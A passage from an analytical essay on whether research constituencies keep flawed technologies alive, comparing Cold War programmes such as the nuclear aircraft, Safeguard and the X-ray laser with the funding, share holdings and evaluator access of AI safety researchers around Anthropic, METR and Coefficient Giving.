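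The government formally ended Plowshare in 1977. LLNL attributes this to environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear technology, while Pell gives more weight to its failure to make money. The two causes are hard to separate, because customers who feared radioactive gas wouldn't have bought it even if a regulator had declared it safe.

Plowshare's supporters were able to get money for two more gas tests after Gasbuggy had shown the problem, but they couldn't create a market for the gas. The Air Force could decide for itself that it needed a nuclear bomber, but a gas company had to satisfy a regulator and then its customers, much as the makers of artificial hearts had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration.

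Project Ketch had little local support and ended faster. Columbia Gas, the AEC and their partners proposed it in 1967 to create gas storage in Pennsylvania with an underground explosion. Residents collected 4,600 signatures against it, and a local newspaper reported that a successful project would employ two to four people. The company withdrew within three months of a hostile public meeting in April 1968. Nobody had spent much on the site or stood to lose a job there. That fits the idea that a project is easier to stop when fewer people have an interest in continuing it, although Ketch's opponents were also unusually well organised.

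### Did ozone research stop the supersonic airliner?

Many jobs depended on the American supersonic airliner. Boeing was to build the aircraft and General Electric the engines, and the government was paying most of the development cost. It had spent roughly $1 billion by the time Congress ended the project in 1971. People often remember the airliner as a threat to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. If ozone research stopped the project, the case would be a good example of a finding that disqualified a technology.

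The dates don't fit that story well. The House voted against further money on 18 March 1971, and the Senate followed on 24 March by 51 votes to 46. In August, the chemist Harold Johnston published his estimate in *Science* that nitrogen oxides from the exhaust of a large fleet could cut the ozone shield by about half. He had taken up the problem seriously only that March, at a scientific meeting that began on the day of the House vote.

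Congress had heard an earlier version of the worry. On 2 March the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that water vapour from the exhaust could reduce ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Supporters of the airliner mocked him for his interest in unidentified flying objects. The margin in the Senate was only five votes, so his testimony might have made a difference. But he had identified the wrong chemical as the main danger, and few scientists had checked his work.

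Legislators had better-established reasons to vote no. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test reactions to sonic booms, and by the end about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. That reaction ruled out most routes over land and so a large part of the market. The airliner would also have been very loud at airports. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government withdraw. Nixon asked Congress for more money instead, and his administration kept the panel's report secret until after the votes.

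Later research also shows the risk of relying on an early finding. When chemists remeasured some key reactions in the late 1970s, their models predicted little ozone loss from such a fleet, or even a slight gain. Further corrections in the 1980s brought the predicted loss back. A government that had cancelled the airliner only because of Johnston's calculation would have faced calls within a decade to revive it.

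Britain and France put Concorde into service in 1976, although it had much the same technology and sonic boom as the American aircraft. Only 14 flew with airlines. The British government had wanted to withdraw in 1964, but its 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would sue. Walker had this kind of agreement in mind. The comparison is imperfect because Concorde was smaller and further along in development when the Americans gave up, but it suggests that a binding contract can protect a faulty programme better than a large workforce can.

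### The X-ray laser

Johnston could publish in *Science*, but the physicists who doubted the X-ray laser worked under secrecy rules. Livermore designed the laser to destroy Soviet missiles in space with intense beams of X-rays, powered by a nuclear explosion. In the summer of 1982, according to reports that DeWitt cites, Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood met President Reagan and proposed spending $200 million a year on the laser and related systems.

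DeWitt did not work on the laser and could say little in public about whether it worked. He argued instead that it would be of little use even if it worked. The Soviet Union could scatter metal decoys that would look like missiles on radar. Testing the weapon properly would mean exploding it in space, which would probably break the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit. DeWitt wanted a test ban and saw the laser as a new argument against one, so he had his own reasons to oppose the laser. But other people could check his arguments without access to classified information.

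Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, supported research on the laser but thought it was still at an early stage. At the end of 1983, Teller wrote to the White House science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, would not let him send it. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. Physicists at Los Alamos also found that the instruments in some of the tests had probably made the beam look brighter than it was.

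The government dropped the laser by the early 1990s. By then it had turned to interceptors without nuclear warheads, including a plan for thousands of small ones in orbit. Wood and Teller had moved on to promoting that plan before work on the laser had quite ended. A funder may find it easier to get promoters like these to give up a bad idea, but it may then have to judge the next idea on the same people's advice.

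The dispute only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. Woodruff was close to the research and more cautious than the officials who heard about it, as MacKenzie would expect. But Teller was also an insider, and officials heard from him first.

### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to kill people or make an area too dangerous to enter. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, describes the histories of five national programmes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain worked on these weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Egypt probably had a small programme in the 1960s, and Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s. There is no evidence that any of the five countries put such a weapon into service.

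Part of the trouble was that suitable material decayed in storage. An army that wanted to block an area needed material that gave off strong radiation and had a half-life of between several weeks and about a year, because it would otherwise fade too soon or last so long that it could keep out the attacker's own troops. A stockpile would lose at least half its strength every year, so the army would have to keep making more.

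The American advocates of radiological weapons got as far as testing them. They won over some important military and technical officials but failed to persuade the armed services more widely, Congress or senior leaders. Their support ran out after the early stages of Evangelista's five. Chemical weapons already had a budget and an organisation, and nuclear weapons were improving quickly. In Britain, the few advocates of radiological weapons eventually admitted that chemical ones were better.

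Potter and colleagues found that concern for health and safety played only a lesser part in the Soviet decision. The weapons seem to have lost out to established ones mostly because they were inferior. They also had few backers, and the established weapons had far more momentum, as Hughes would have expected. Russia has since shown interest in a giant nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a radioactive payload.

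### What separated the cases

The table's costs for the nuclear aircraft, Safeguard and Plowshare come from Brookings' *Top Ten Least Accountable Nuclear Weapons Programs* and are in 1996 dollars. The figures for the airliner and the X-ray laser are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Main backers | Money | Serious fault | Early warning | End | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | Air Force, aircraft makers, Congress's atomic energy committee | $7.0 billion | Heavy shielding, poor performance | 1948, expert panel | 1961 | President Kennedy |
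| Safeguard | President Nixon, Pentagon | $21.3 billion | Vulnerable radars, too few interceptors | 1969, president's science advisers | 1975–76 | Congress |
| Plowshare | AEC, Livermore, gas companies | $0.7 billion | Fallout, radioactive gas | 1967, Livermore itself | Last test 1973, closed 1977 | Federal government, after companies failed to sell the gas |
| Supersonic airliner | Boeing, General Electric, President Nixon | About $1 billion | Sonic boom, noise, cost | 1964, government flight tests | 1971 | Congress |
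| X-ray laser | Teller, Wood, Livermore | $200 million a year requested | Easy countermeasures, overstated results | 1983, Livermore physicists | Early 1990s | Federal government |
| Radiological weapons | Small groups of scientists and officers | Not known | Hard to produce, worse than rival weapons | 1940s and 1950s | Late 1950s in the US and Soviet Union | Armed forces and governments |

People inside the programmes found or confirmed many of the faults, so a research constituency does not always hide bad news. But finding a fault from inside did not speed up the decision. The Army's doubts about Safeguard went to Kissinger, who kept defending the system. Woodruff's correction never left the laboratory. Outside scientists knew less about Safeguard than Bell did, yet they came within one vote of stopping it because they could speak to senators directly.

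Every programme also had an alternative. The Air Force had missiles and could refuel bombers in the air, gas companies had ordinary drilling, and Boeing was already selling the 747. The alternative to Safeguard was a treaty that limited both sides' defences. An alternative lets a sponsor drop the technology but keep the goal, and it gives some insiders another job to move to. Still, a good alternative isn't always enough to stop a programme. Concorde had the same alternatives as the American airliner and went ahead.

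Evidence contributed to most of these decisions but rarely settled them alone. Kennedy's cancellation came closest to being settled by evidence, since he cited the poor prospects for a useful aircraft, but he also faced another $1 billion in costs and had no history with the project. Congress knew the main objections to Safeguard in 1969 but did not act on them until 1975, when the treaty had ruled out expanding the system and the running costs were about to start. Sponsors of ocean iron fertilization withdrew before the experiments had shown whether it worked.

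The gaps between warning and cancellation somewhat support the claim that momentum slows decisions. They were 13 years for the nuclear aircraft, about seven for the airliner and six for Safeguard. But there is no good estimate of how long a sponsor with no constituency behind it would have taken to cancel. Some delay is reasonable while engineers try to fix a fault, and the president caused more of Safeguard's delay than its builders did.

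Six cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and they are well known partly because they failed. Brookings compiled its list from programmes that the government had cancelled. That list would omit a technology that entered service with a serious fault and stayed in use, as well as any fault that nobody found or that remains secret. Most of the cases are American, military and from the Cold War, when money was plentiful and secrecy made criticism difficult.

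The dates of the warnings have a similar bias, because in hindsight we pick out the critics who were right. Gamow doubted inertial navigation and was wrong. A sponsor who stopped at the first expert warning would have given up the nuclear aircraft in 1948, but would also have given up inertial guidance.

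## How to weigh the two effects against each other

A funder deciding whether to start a research programme doesn't yet know which early warnings will prove right. She can still ask whether the programme would make people more or less likely to end up using a bad technology. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates what the answer depends on.

Suppose a technology is in fact unacceptable, although nobody knows this yet. Four chances matter:

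- *d*: the chance that research finds the fault
- *a*: the chance that someone uses the technology despite the finding
- *b*: the chance that someone uses it if research misses the fault
- *u*: the chance that someone uses it if there is no research programme

With research, the chance of wrongful use is *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*. Research reduces wrongful use only if this total is below *u*.

Let *d* be 0.6, *a* 0.1 and *b* 0.5. Research finds the fault six times in ten, and people still use the technology in a tenth of those cases, which contributes 0.06. Research misses the fault four times in ten, and they use it in half of those cases, which contributes 0.20. The total is 0.26, so the programme does harm if *u* is 0.2 and good if *u* is 0.3.

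Lobbying raises *a*. The table holds *d* and *b* constant and shows how far research would then raise or lower the chance of wrongful use.

| Chance of use despite the finding (*a*) | Chance of wrongful use with research | Change if *u* is 0.2 | Change if *u* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | None | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
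| 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

If *u* is 0.3, the programme starts to do harm once *a* passes about 0.17. In the last row *a* equals *b*, so finding the fault makes no difference to what people do. Andow thought critics of geoengineering research were worried about this kind of insensitivity, and the last row is the extreme case of it.

If *u* is 0.2, research breaks even only when *a* is zero, meaning that the sponsor never uses the technology after bad news. When research misses the fault, the reassuring result makes people more confident and raises the chance of use from one in five to one half. To benefit from research, such a sponsor needs it to find more faults, or needs to be more cautious after reassuring results. A constituency can make both less likely by avoiding experiments that might expose faults and by overselling good results.

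In the model, a technology is either used or not, so Safeguard would count as a complete failure, even though Congress closed the system almost as soon as it was finished.

### The chance of use without research

Nobody has measured *u*. The cancelled programmes compared earlier provide some evidence about *a*, because they show how sponsors responded to faults. But they all had research programmes, and measuring *u* would require knowing what would have happened without one.

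A rough guess is possible for some technologies. Nobody could have flown a nuclear-powered bomber without years of research, so *u* was close to zero and research could only increase the chance of wrongful use. Fertilizing the ocean needs little more than a ship and a load of iron. Long and Scott's article in Issues in Science and Technology mentions a company that spread iron off western Canada without permission, hoping to sell carbon credits, though this was not use without research, because oceanographers had already shown that iron makes algae bloom.

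For any one funder, *u* also includes use that follows from somebody else's research. If a public agency stays out of solar geoengineering, Stardust may carry on. The agency should then compare its own programme with the one Stardust would run alone, not with no research at all.

### Counting the good technologies

A funder who only wanted to avoid wrongful use would turn down a lot of valuable research. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology is good, and that research would raise the chance of using a good one from 0.2 to 0.6. In the example where *u* is 0.2, research also raises the chance of using a bad one by 0.06. Leaving aside its cost, the research is worth funding unless a bad technology would do more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a good one would do good, which is possible for a technology that affects the whole planet.

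*The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2022) estimates the benefit of research in dollars. It uses an economic model in which a single planner for the whole world weighs the cost of climate policy against the damage from warming. In the model, a one-third reduction by 2030 in uncertainty about how well solar geoengineering works was worth around $4.5 trillion, while a large research programme might cost about $2 billion.

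They also treated a lobbying constituency as one possible source of overconfidence. A planner who wrongly felt certain until 2050 that the technology worked perfectly would lose $1.9 trillion, compared with about $10 trillion from a ban on using it until 2050.

Two assumptions make the lobby look less harmful in this comparison. First, none of the five possible versions of the technology in the calculation is clearly unacceptable. Even the worst cuts global climate damage by 45%, though some regions could be worse off. Second, Harding and colleagues assume that perfect information arrives in 2050 and ends the overconfidence at once, but people who fear a lobby expect it to survive bad news. The estimates are therefore more useful for showing what a good technology could be worth than how much harm a lobby could do.

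### A model with three generations

*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas et al., 2017) models the decision to research solar geoengineering using three generations. The first decides whether to do the research. The second decides how much to spend on cutting emissions, and can do the research itself if the first did not. The third finds out how bad climate change is and decides whether to use the technology, which might reduce the damage or make it worse.

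In this model, research always reveals which kind of technology it is, and the third generation never uses a technology that research has shown to be harmful. In the simpler model's terms, *d* is 1 and *a* is 0. All three generations want the same things from the technology, and there is no lobby.

Research still makes deployment more likely. If the second generation learns that the technology is safe, it spends less on cutting emissions. Severe climate change then becomes more likely, and so does the use of the technology. Quaas and colleagues call this a slippery slope, but it only increases the use of a technology that works, whereas Jamieson worried that people would use one they should have rejected.

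They found that the first generation might refuse the research, even if it were free, if it cared more about the third generation than the second did. In one of their examples, the first generation gives a loss to the third 97% of the weight it gives an equal loss to the second, but the second gives a loss to the third only 55% of the weight it gives an equal loss to itself. The first generation may then prefer to leave the second without the knowledge the research would produce, so that the second doesn't relax its efforts to cut emissions.

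This is not enough on its own. If research showed that the technology was harmful, the second generation would cut emissions more, which would also protect the third. Refusing free research makes sense only if these extra cuts are too small to make up for the smaller cuts after good news.

An appendix covers the case where the second generation wouldn't do the research. If the third generation would then use the technology without knowing whether it was safe, earlier research can make deployment less likely, especially if the technology is probably harmful. If the third generation would refuse to use it without knowing, earlier research can only make deployment more likely. So even without a lobby, the result depends on *u*, which measures what people would do if they didn't know whether the technology was safe.

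An earlier model comes closer to including a lobby. In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz found that a ban on development could be rational. As Quaas and colleagues describe it, the later generation may be biased towards using the technology, and the earlier one may decline to develop it if that bias is strong and development is expensive. But the earlier generation only chooses whether the technology will be available, so its research can't uncover a disqualifying fault. The more recent model allows for such a finding but leaves out the lobby, so neither model weighs the two effects against each other.

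### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Long and Scott suggested several rules that might make sponsors more likely to act on bad news, as did Callies. Callies wrote in 2019 that nobody was using stage gates or opposing teams for geoengineering, so most of the evidence on such rules comes from other fields, especially medicine.

Drug regulation is the best-studied case of requiring approval at each stage. Garzón-Vico (2019) cites research showing that 85% of biotechnology projects that begin human trials fail before reaching the market. Companies abandon many of these projects themselves, so the figure doesn't show how well the regulator resists pressure.

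*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug, but doesn't have to follow the vote. Between 2010 and 2021, committees voted against 66 new drugs, and the FDA approved eight of them, or 12%, within a year.

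This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring *a*, but the match is rough. A committee may vote no because the evidence is thin, not because the drug is bad. By November 2022 the agency had approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose negative vote had not been replaced by a later one. Many of those approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence. The agency may also have intended to refuse many of the other drugs whatever the committee said.

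The FDA has been asking for this advice less often, holding 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A funder who sets up an outside check should therefore decide in advance when officials have to use it.

A company or laboratory that sets its own rules for stopping may benefit much less from them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. Neither giving them better information nor having them commit to their own decision rules at the launch greatly reduced the bias. This is a reason for someone outside a programme to write its stopping rules. It also counts against relying on research alone, since the executives continued despite having the bad news.

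The idea of having one team develop research and another look for its problems came from weapons laboratories. Long and Scott explain that the laboratories did this because secrecy made ordinary peer review difficult. There is little systematic evidence about how well it worked. With the X-ray laser, physicists at Los Alamos found a measurement problem, but Livermore's director blocked Roy Woodruff's correction of Teller's claims. A critical team can raise *d* by finding more faults, but to lower *a* it also needs to be able to report directly to the decision-makers.

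The evidence is better for institutes that study many options. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Some belonged to established companies with many products, and others to young companies with nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

| | Established companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
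|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from the first to the second phase of trials within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in the second phase | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Second-phase drugs moved to the third phase | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The young companies pushed more drugs forward, but those drugs did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only promising drug because they might lose the company, or the value of what they had learned about the drug. Established companies may also be better at choosing drugs and running trials, but inexperience doesn't easily explain why the young companies with the most money did worst. Those short of cash had to persuade new investors before continuing, and they behaved more like the established companies. These results suggest that a funder should pay for one stage at a time and prefer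 institutes with several projects.

A broad remit is not always enough. Los Alamos did a lot of other research, and its director still fought the test ban. The other work has to replace what people would lose. Stockpile stewardship did this for the weapons laboratories in the 1990s, at great expense.

There is more enthusiasm for rewarding negative results than evidence that it works. Long and Scott wanted funders and universities to publicise and reward findings that an idea would not work. They recalled that NASA scientists in the early years applauded when an uncrewed rocket blew up, but this doesn't show that the applause changed any decisions. Rules that force researchers to disclose their results have been studied more closely, in drug trials where companies had a reason to hide those results.

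In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics but had different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial than when it hadn't, even against the same competitors.

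Selective publication seems to explain most of the gap. Trials were more likely to be published if they favoured the sponsor's drug, while measured differences in patients, doses and trial length explained very little. So a company's researchers could run a sound trial and the public record would still be misleading. The effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other disclosure rules and habits were changing too, so registration may not be the only cause. Registration also doesn't ensure that results become available. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

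The same research offers some support for public funding without patents, because it shows how a financial stake can distort the evidence. Long and Scott thought geoengineering research should not produce patents for this reason. But public money paid for the nuclear aircraft, the Clinch River reactor and both weapons laboratories, and all had determined defenders. Removing patents takes away one motive for pressing for use, but people still want to keep a job, a laboratory or a contract in their district.

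### Five conditions that strengthen a constituency

The cases and the evidence on safeguards suggest five conditions under which a research constituency is more likely to get its way against the evidence:

- Sole expertise: nearly everyone who can judge the technology works on it. Few people outside Los Alamos and Livermore could say whether a secret warhead would still work without testing.
- Access to decision-makers: researchers can reach the people who control the money or the decision. The artificial-heart contractors recovered their funding through senators and an advisory council.
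- Income tied to use: the researchers or their backers earn much more if people use the technology than if it fails. Stardust's investors are in this position, and so were the manufacturers in Oostrom's trials.
- No alternative mission: the people involved have nothing comparable to move to. This was the trouble for the companies with one cancer drug. Bell Laboratories wanted to leave missile defence, and told the government plainly how little Safeguard would do.
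- Control over what is published: the constituency can keep bad results from outsiders. A drug company can do this by leaving a trial unpublished, and a weapons laboratory by refusing to send a letter.

These conditions affect different parts of the model. Control over publication mainly lowers *d*, because a fault that stays in a company's files can't influence anyone outside the company. Access mainly raises *a*. Sole expertise can do both, since outsiders may not notice a fault and may not feel able to argue when insiders dismiss it.

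The oceanographers who wanted more iron experiments met few of these five conditions, and they waited more than a decade. They published their results, scientists in neighbouring fields could criticise them, and most of the oceanographers could study something else. A constituency evidently doesn't need all five conditions to influence policy. In 1978 the weapons laboratories met at least three and helped to weaken a treaty that the president wanted, even though their scientists' salaries didn't depend on anyone using a bomb.

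The conditions often occur together, so the cases can't show how much each one matters. Access probably matters most once a fault is public, because a constituency can no longer hide the problem and has to persuade someone to overlook it. But the list comes from programmes whose outcomes were already known, and a fairer test would apply it to research still under way.

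## Who pays AI safety researchers and what they stand to lose

AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, is a fairer test of the five conditions because nobody yet knows how it will turn out. The field includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), evaluation (testing what it can do and tends to do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Safety researchers are a constituency for deployment only if they gain when companies put more powerful AI into use or lose when companies hold back, which depends largely on who pays them.

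### People and money

The most recent headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, uses a spreadsheet of known organisations to estimate that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical research in 2025 and 500 on other work, such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Readers pointed out organisations missing from the list, so the total of 1,100 is probably too low. Funding has also grown a lot since then.

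Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grant-makers as of 1 November and estimates their giving from published grants, job adverts and private communications. The estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but they count some money twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
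|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
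| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

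The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is much less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and young people's use of AI as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

Manifund's figures leave out most government spending and what developers spend on their own safety teams, so they don't give the shares of the whole field's funding that come from companies, philanthropy and governments. Britain started the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so developers pay for part of what looks like government research. In the United States, two federal agencies are offering universities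 awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million over three years. It hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI developed AI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed both relationships when it announced the grant.

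Dario Amodei and another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, were already working with colleagues on training AI from human feedback. In this method, people choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. The researchers wanted to teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT.

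The 2017 grant doesn't deserve the credit or the blame for this, since the work began before the money arrived. The work is probably the clearest example of safety research helping to put AI into wide use. The researchers didn't have to lobby anyone, because their method made the product better. Tang's typology includes this route to deployment.

In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of their early employees came from the safety community. Tallinn led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested. So the people or institutions behind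 four of the funders on Manifund's list helped start a company whose products safety researchers study. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Jamieson imagined researchers pressing somebody else to use their technology, but at Anthropic, people who had worked on safety came to make that decision themselves. They could argue that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, cautious people should build it, but by acting on that argument they also added another AI developer.

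### Expertise and access

Computer scientists can test an AI model once it is on sale, so they depend less on insiders than senators did on bomb designers. But outsiders can't easily find out what an unreleased model can do, or how fast a company is improving its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had to send people to Anthropic to study the second question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data.

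METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Anthropic's permission to do the work was worth more, and the company could refuse it next time. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but not necessarily a reason to want more deployment. Anthropic benefits from an evaluator that other people trust, so it would also lose something by shutting METR out.

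Safety researchers who work for a developer have much better access to the people in charge, some of whom used to be safety researchers. Other safety researchers move between developers, evaluators and funders. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. He now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation with $160 million from Coefficient. Michael Belinsky ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, and left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

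Three careers can't show how common such moves are. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be tactful about its models, but one who has already worked there may know better where to look for faults.

### Shares and donations

Employees' shares are the strongest financial link between safety research and deployment. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. About half of its employees take part in a programme for donating their shares. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees.

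Giving shares away reduces an employee's personal stake, but it can increase the amount she wants to protect. Suppose she owns $4 million of shares and pledges half of them to safety charities. With a three-for-one match, the charities expect $8 million. If the share price halves before anyone sells, she loses $1 million of her own money and her charities lose $4 million. If she cares about their work, she has more reason to worry about the share price than if she had made no pledge. She would also have to weigh that loss against any harm the company might do, which she may well take seriously, having pledged half her shares to prevent such harm.

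At $95 a share, employees had pledged an estimated $23 billion, which would be matched with about $53 billion in additional shares. If a tenth of the combined $76 billion went to AI safety, it would be about four times what Manifund expects all its listed funders to give in 2026. But employees may prefer other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentions global health and animal welfare groups among those hoping for donations, and reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, those employees can't fully end their financial interest in the company, even if they want to.

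Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing for the share sale, the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. It has put another 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund and may add 2% for every 50% rise in its value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests using the fund for donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Safety research stays inside the company, so perhaps few safety researchers depend on this fund.

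The philanthropists Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If the nonprofit funds safety research, the researchers' income still depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

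Manifund reports that Coefficient said in October 2026 that it would by default donate its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its AI grantees would then have nothing to gain from those companies' success. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### Is there other work to go to?

In 2026 a safety researcher who leaves a developer has many options. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for staff. It thinks many employees of AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and its new programme for founders offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The managers in Guedj and Scharfstein's study, who had only one cancer drug to work on, were in a much weaker position.

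Employees who resign generally keep the shares they have already earned, and those shares would lose value if governments paused AI development. An employee can therefore find it fairly easy to leave and still have a financial reason not to campaign for a pause.

Researchers at nonprofits mostly depend on the approval of grantmakers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Few people control this money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

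A researcher who loses Coefficient's confidence would struggle to replace the money. Long and Scott described this fear of losing funding, but it doesn't obviously push anyone towards deployment. Moskovitz says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, and Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Researchers who want to please these funders might be more tempted to exaggerate the danger.

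### Control over what is published

Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's report, and METR could tell readers about the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

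Roy Woodruff had no such right at Livermore, where the director stopped his correction about the X-ray laser. Readers of METR's report know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, since the evidence could help competitors, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing results could give the same reason. METR still published a disagreement with the company on the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

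Employees of AI companies usually have less freedom than METR because they need their company's approval to publish research on its internal systems. Researchers who study publicly available models don't need permission, though they may miss faults that only show up inside a company.

### The case that safety funding feeds deployment

Safety research often makes AI products more valuable. Anthropic says that its research on safety and interpretability has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". A bank is more likely to buy a model that follows instructions and rarely invents facts, and some of the research that makes a model reliable in these ways also helps prevent serious harm. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to fund research into faults it can fix, but much less reason to fund research into whether it should stop development.

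Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the safety community, thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe its methods can solve the safety problems (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). If the problems go well beyond those methods, he thinks things look grim for everyone. A company's safety staff could do excellent work on the problems within reach and still make it easier for the company to carry on despite the others.

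Safety researchers may also lend the company credibility. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published just before the share sale, objects to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If investors, regulators or talented engineers trust the company more because safety researchers work there, those researchers can help deployment without arguing for it.

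Bass (2026), who is outside the field, published the most direct version of the constituency argument. In an X post calling for a congressional investigation, he argued that METR and its funders can't afford to let Anthropic fail. By his account, the stake that Moskovitz gave up went to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient's grants, and rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He concluded that METR is effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

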